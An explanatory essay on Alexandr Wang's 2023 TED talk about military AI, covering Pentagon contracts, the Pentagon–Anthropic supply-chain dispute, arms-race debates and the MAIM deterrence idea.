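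Later events in Ukraine support Wang's claim about the value of data. Ukraine now offers its allies access to battlefield data for training AI, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. In June 2026 an American start-up, Enabled Intelligence, added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its training library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. The footage, equal to 57 years of continuous video, shows real equipment under real camouflage. A country can therefore get good military data from an ally, without having to recover it from its own neglected hard drives.

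American forces now rely on AI in combat too. Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told a House committee that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and managing targets, had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He described Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, as proof that the Pentagon's approach works. Stanley has an interest in presenting the system as a success, and a faster process can also produce mistakes faster.

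Wang predicted in 2023 that AI would be the dominant force in warfare within ten years, and more than a third of that time has passed. He didn't define "dominant". If he meant that most serious militaries would depend on AI to find targets and guide weapons, the prediction looks likely to come true early. He could also have meant that the side with better AI would usually win, but there is no good evidence for that yet. Both sides in Ukraine use AI, and they still fire huge numbers of shells and lose huge numbers of soldiers.

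### Do technology companies refuse to help?

Google is the obvious example of a company turning away from Pentagon work. In 2017 it began supplying AI for Project Maven, a new Pentagon programme for identifying objects in drone footage. The next year, thousands of employees signed a protest letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war and could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to its customers. They also expected the work to damage Google's reputation and its ability to hire. About a dozen employees resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons.

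Companies also had practical reasons to avoid military work. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Wang at the CSIS event and had worked in the Pentagon's AI office, recalled two common arguments from those years, that a company's best people would quit and that the Pentagon was a terrible customer on which it would lose money. Wang said that Scale's own investors and employees were sceptical of military work and that some of the employees left over it. The fear of losing money has nothing to do with a taboo, so an appeal to patriotism won't fix it, though better procurement might.

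The claim that companies had "largely shied away" was too strong in April 2023. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had chosen Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. The claim fitted LLM developers better, since OpenAI's rules still banned military use.

OpenAI dropped that blanket ban in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google removed its pledge about weapons in February 2025. By the end of July 2025, the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. A little over two years after the talk, the industry had done most of what Wang asked.

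The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, one of its new suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth's January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of citizens is incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon also has a serious argument that elected governments and the law should decide how an army fights, and that a commander can't depend on a tool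 whose maker may object halfway through a war.

In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the rulings so far conflict. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

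In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

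Anthropic had signed up for government work but refused two uses of its technology, so it doesn't fit the talk's picture of a technology company that regards such work as taboo. The way it was treated could push other companies in either direction. Some will accept any lawful use to keep their contracts, while others may decide that the safest way to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon is never to supply it.

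## How was the talk received, and is "arms race" the right description?

The talk drew little published reaction, and most of it was friendly. Critics have focused on Wang's later statements and on the general idea of an AI arms race. They are right that military AI didn't fit the usual scholarly definition of an arms race in 2023, though American spending plans have since moved closer to it. Their more serious objection is that calling the competition a race can make both the United States and China less safe, and Wang has since co-written a paper with a similar warning.

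### Reactions to the talk

Axios called Wang's argument "impassioned" and reported two shows of hands about AI in general, in which most of the TED audience said it excited them and most also said it scared them. TED released the talk as a podcast in July 2023, and its technology podcast featured Wang again in October. The trade site Help Net Security included the talk, without criticism, in its list *6 free artificial intelligence TED Talks you can watch right now*. A student at Ohio State University wrote about the talk, agreeing with it and suggesting that the public still pictured war as it had been in Afghanistan. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply.

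The clearest contrast with Wang's talk came from another on the same stage, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023), which called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI. Both men feared a flood of convincing falsehoods. Marcus wanted a worldwide body because he blamed unreliable systems that companies release too fast, which is a problem in every country. Wang mostly blamed hostile states and wanted America to have better AI than they do. A government could in principle pursue both aims, but a global regulator would need China's cooperation, which is hard for a government to get after publicly promising to defeat China.

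### "America must win the AI war"

Later versions of Wang's argument got more attention. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A QR code led to a letter with a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

A month later Wang appeared at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. His interviewer, the Axios journalist Felix Salmon, asked who in the audience agreed with the advertisement. Two hands went up, and most of the room then voted against, according to TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025) and Tech Edition's *Web Summit attendees push back against Scale AI CEO’s call* (2025). Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reported "less than half a dozen" in agreement. The vote suggests that the slogan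 has little appeal outside the United States. It is weak evidence about whether Wang is right about China, since someone from Doha or Nairobi could accept all of his analysis and still not want America to win.

Salmon asked what America was fighting for. Wang answered that nearly every country will build its AI on either American or Chinese technology, and that the ideology built into it is what matters. He pointed to a Chinese government plan from 2017, said China saw AI as a chance to "leapfrog", and brought up Los Alamos again. Salmon then raised Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance and asked whether a country in the Middle East or Africa had any good option. According to TRT World, a Turkish state channel whose account is openly hostile to Wang, he said American technology was better and closer to free-speech values.

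This defence is about whose products the world uses, while the TED talk was about military power. Scale had also just signed a five-year deal to supply AI tools to the government of Qatar, a monarchy whose emir holds most of the power. That fitted oddly with the end of Wang's TED talk, where he warned against the rise of an authoritarian regime. He could reply that Qatar is better off with American AI than with Chinese AI. That may be true, but the contest is then partly between two suppliers, one of which is Wang's own company.

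### Does it matter that Wang sells the remedy?

Transformer discusses the advertisement and Wang's 2023 testimony alongside Scale's Pentagon contracts, and notes that Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, is a former Scale executive. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the site that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues more generally, without naming Wang, that companies that profit from the threat of conflict probably promote the race story for the money.

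The most damaging report is *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation by Jeans and Cai. They reported that in the autumn of 2022, about six months before the TED talk, Wang pushed through a pilot deal to provide TikTok with insights for its advertisers. Their sources said that some Scale executives objected, fearing for the company's government business. Scale dropped the deal within a month, after Forbes revealed that TikTok's parent company had planned to track particular Americans through the app. Wang told Forbes that "no data or money was ever exchanged with TikTok", and John Brennan, who ran Scale's public-sector business, said Scale had no current contract with TikTok. If the report is right, Wang was less strict with himself than with the technologists he criticized in his talk, though this doesn't affect whether China is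 ahead.

The same investigation offers some reason to doubt that Wang gave the talk for quick profit. Scale had earned about $90 million from public government contracts since 2020, while its commercial business was bringing in money at a rate of $750 million a year by late 2023. Scale had not yet received any money from the $249 million Pentagon award, and 70 other companies could compete for the same funds. But three former employees said Wang had expected government contracts to be easy money, and Scale's military business has grown a great deal since.

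A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, which, like Scale, supplies the Pentagon. An interest matters most when the public has only the seller's word. For example, according to Jeans and Cai's sources, an Army colonel complained that Scale had overstated its work with his corps on Donovan, its language-model product, though Brennan said the company stood by its press release. Wang's unsupported claim that everything in an AI war comes down to data deserves the same caution.

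### Is it an arms race?

Scholars of war define "arms race" fairly precisely. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more rivals of comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military budgets normally grow by 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, sometimes by 20–25%.

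Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions but not the one on spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, he put the share at about 1% and said, "That is not an arms race. That is not even a priority."

He is right about the definition, but it is about growth, so AI's small share of military spending can't settle the question. If AI takes 1% of a military budget and then doubles in a year, the whole budget grows by only 1% as a result, which nobody would call an arms race. A test based on total spending will therefore miss the early years of a race in any single technology. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before adjusting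 for inflation. But new programmes often grow quickly from a small base, so this doesn't show that there was a race either.

The strongest evidence against Scharre's view is the surge in the 2027 request for autonomous warfare. Congress looks likely to provide only a small part of it, but even that would be several times the 2026 budget. Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on the other side, and China publishes too little for anyone to check whether that is happening.

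Scharre instead calls the contest an "adoption competition", according to the summary of his interview with Rodriguez. Both militaries can draw on good commercial AI, so the advantage goes to the one whose institutions adopt it fastest and use it well. This is very close to Wang's own premise that whoever integrates AI fastest and most effectively wins. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for many years, rejects most talk of an AI race, but he suggests in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the military edge may go to whoever can certify, integrate and deploy usable systems fastest. He cites reports that planners of this year's Iran campaign used a 20-month-old AI model because certification took so long.

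So the critics and Wang agree on more than their language suggests, but they differ on how much China matters. If slow certification is holding the Pentagon back, the Pentagon should fix it regardless of what China spends. In an arms race, by contrast, each side decides how much it needs by looking at the other. Wang's talk combines both kinds of reasoning, starting with a spending gap with China and ending with a call to look after American data better.

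### Is China running the same race?

Graylin argues that the two countries have different goals. American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, while China wants good-enough AI throughout its economy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says China's "AI Plus" plan aims to get AI into about 70% of industry within four or five years. He also notes that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are perhaps twice as good as Huawei's, because it wanted its own chipmakers to survive. A country racing to build AGI would have bought them. Kyle Chan similarly describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

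This is a good objection to the idea, common in Washington, that both governments are racing to build AGI. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats that race as real and likely to intensify. But Wang's TED talk was about weapons and never mentioned AGI. A plan for factories and hospitals is poor evidence of what the PLA wants, and the PLA was already buying AI for drones and surveillance in 2020. The refusal of the chips is also ambiguous, because a government that expected decades of rivalry and American export controls would want its own chip industry too.

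China's stated plans give Wang some support. The 2017 plan he cited in Doha set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told the same Brookings podcast that the race idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China", while in America it is used more to justify policies after the fact. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, points to Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan, which would be a serious danger even if Beijing had no interest in AGI.

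### Can talk of a race cause one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned about this five years before the talk. They distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and assessed the dangers of both, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Werner describes one way it could happen. If American companies keep announcing that whoever leads in AI will dominate for good, Chinese leaders may believe them. They would then have reason either to spend heavily on catching up or to stop the Americans, perhaps by attacking the supply of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Americans would see either response as proof they had been right.

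It is hard to show that this has happened. American fears of losing an AI race grew rapidly after China published its 2017 plan, so the talk was at least partly a response to something real. There is better evidence that belief in a race erodes caution. Lawfare reports that Hegseth's case for tolerating imperfect alignment rests on his view that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". Transformer recounts an exchange at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told Sacks that the American government's new AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

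Even without a rival, armed forces can hurt themselves by rushing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre rejects the term "arms race", but he worries about race-like pressure, especially if each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines are faster.

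### The bomb and the missile gap

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that Americans have repeatedly raced against opponents who weren't racing. They cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four and the United States about forty.

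The pair chose their cases to make a point, and intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Still, the missile gap is uncomfortably similar to Wang's tenfold spending gap, which comes mostly from the choice of what to count.

Their other case is the atomic bomb, Wang's only precedent for his rule that the country that integrates new technology fastest wins. Fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists who built the American one. But Germany had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, and it surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. Belfield and Ruhl say the scientists were right to push ahead, given what they knew in 1942. Even so, the United States turned out to have no rival in the race, and Germany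 was defeated with conventional weapons. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which was already close to defeat, and historians still argue over how far the bombings caused its surrender.

The years after the war don't support the analogy much either. During America's four-year nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Roggeveen, of Australia's Lowy Institute, doubts that coming second, third or fourth in nuclear weapons made much difference in the Cold War. The fall of France in 1940 would have been a better example for Wang. The French and British had more tanks than the Germans, but the Germans put radios in theirs and massed them in armoured divisions. Germany won that campaign through better integration, although it later lost the war.

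### Would an American lead deter China or alarm it?

A lead can deter only if the other side knows about it. During the Cold War, each superpower could detect the other's nuclear tests and, once it had satellites, count missile silos. Wang concedes in the talk that nobody knows how to compare two countries' AI. CEPA, an American think tank, similarly argues that public statistics vary so much that a careful selection can support any story. Comparison is even harder because countries have to hide some of their most useful capabilities. If a military shows off its best cyberattack, for example, the enemy can repair the weakness it depends on.

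China might therefore underestimate an American lead and attack anyway, or overestimate it and panic. The kind of lead matters too. Thousands of drones that could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would threaten China only if it invaded, as a deterrent should. AI that could find China's hidden nuclear missiles would threaten its ability to retaliate whether or not it invaded, and Chinese leaders might respond by building more missiles or preparing to fire them sooner. Wang doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of lead in his talk.

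Wang has since co-written a much more careful account, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It came out weeks after the advertisement and describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

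The paper doesn't strictly contradict the talk, since one can believe in MAIM and still want better military drones. But it fits badly with "America must win the AI war", because a rival that believed the slogan would have a reason for sabotage. MAIM also makes the measurement problem more pressing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to decide before a rival's project succeeds whether it is becoming dangerous, using whatever its spies can find out.

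By November 2026, Wang was calling the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He also criticised the "lazy thinking" in his industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He now supports a ban on AI systems improving themselves, but it would do little good unless China observed it too.

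It is still unclear whether such cooperation is possible. The National Institute for Public Policy expects China to sign AI agreements and then cheat, and software is easier to hide than a missile silo. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, takes a middle position he calls "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent a war, according to 80,000 Hours. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. They gave experts two years to write a text but did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.
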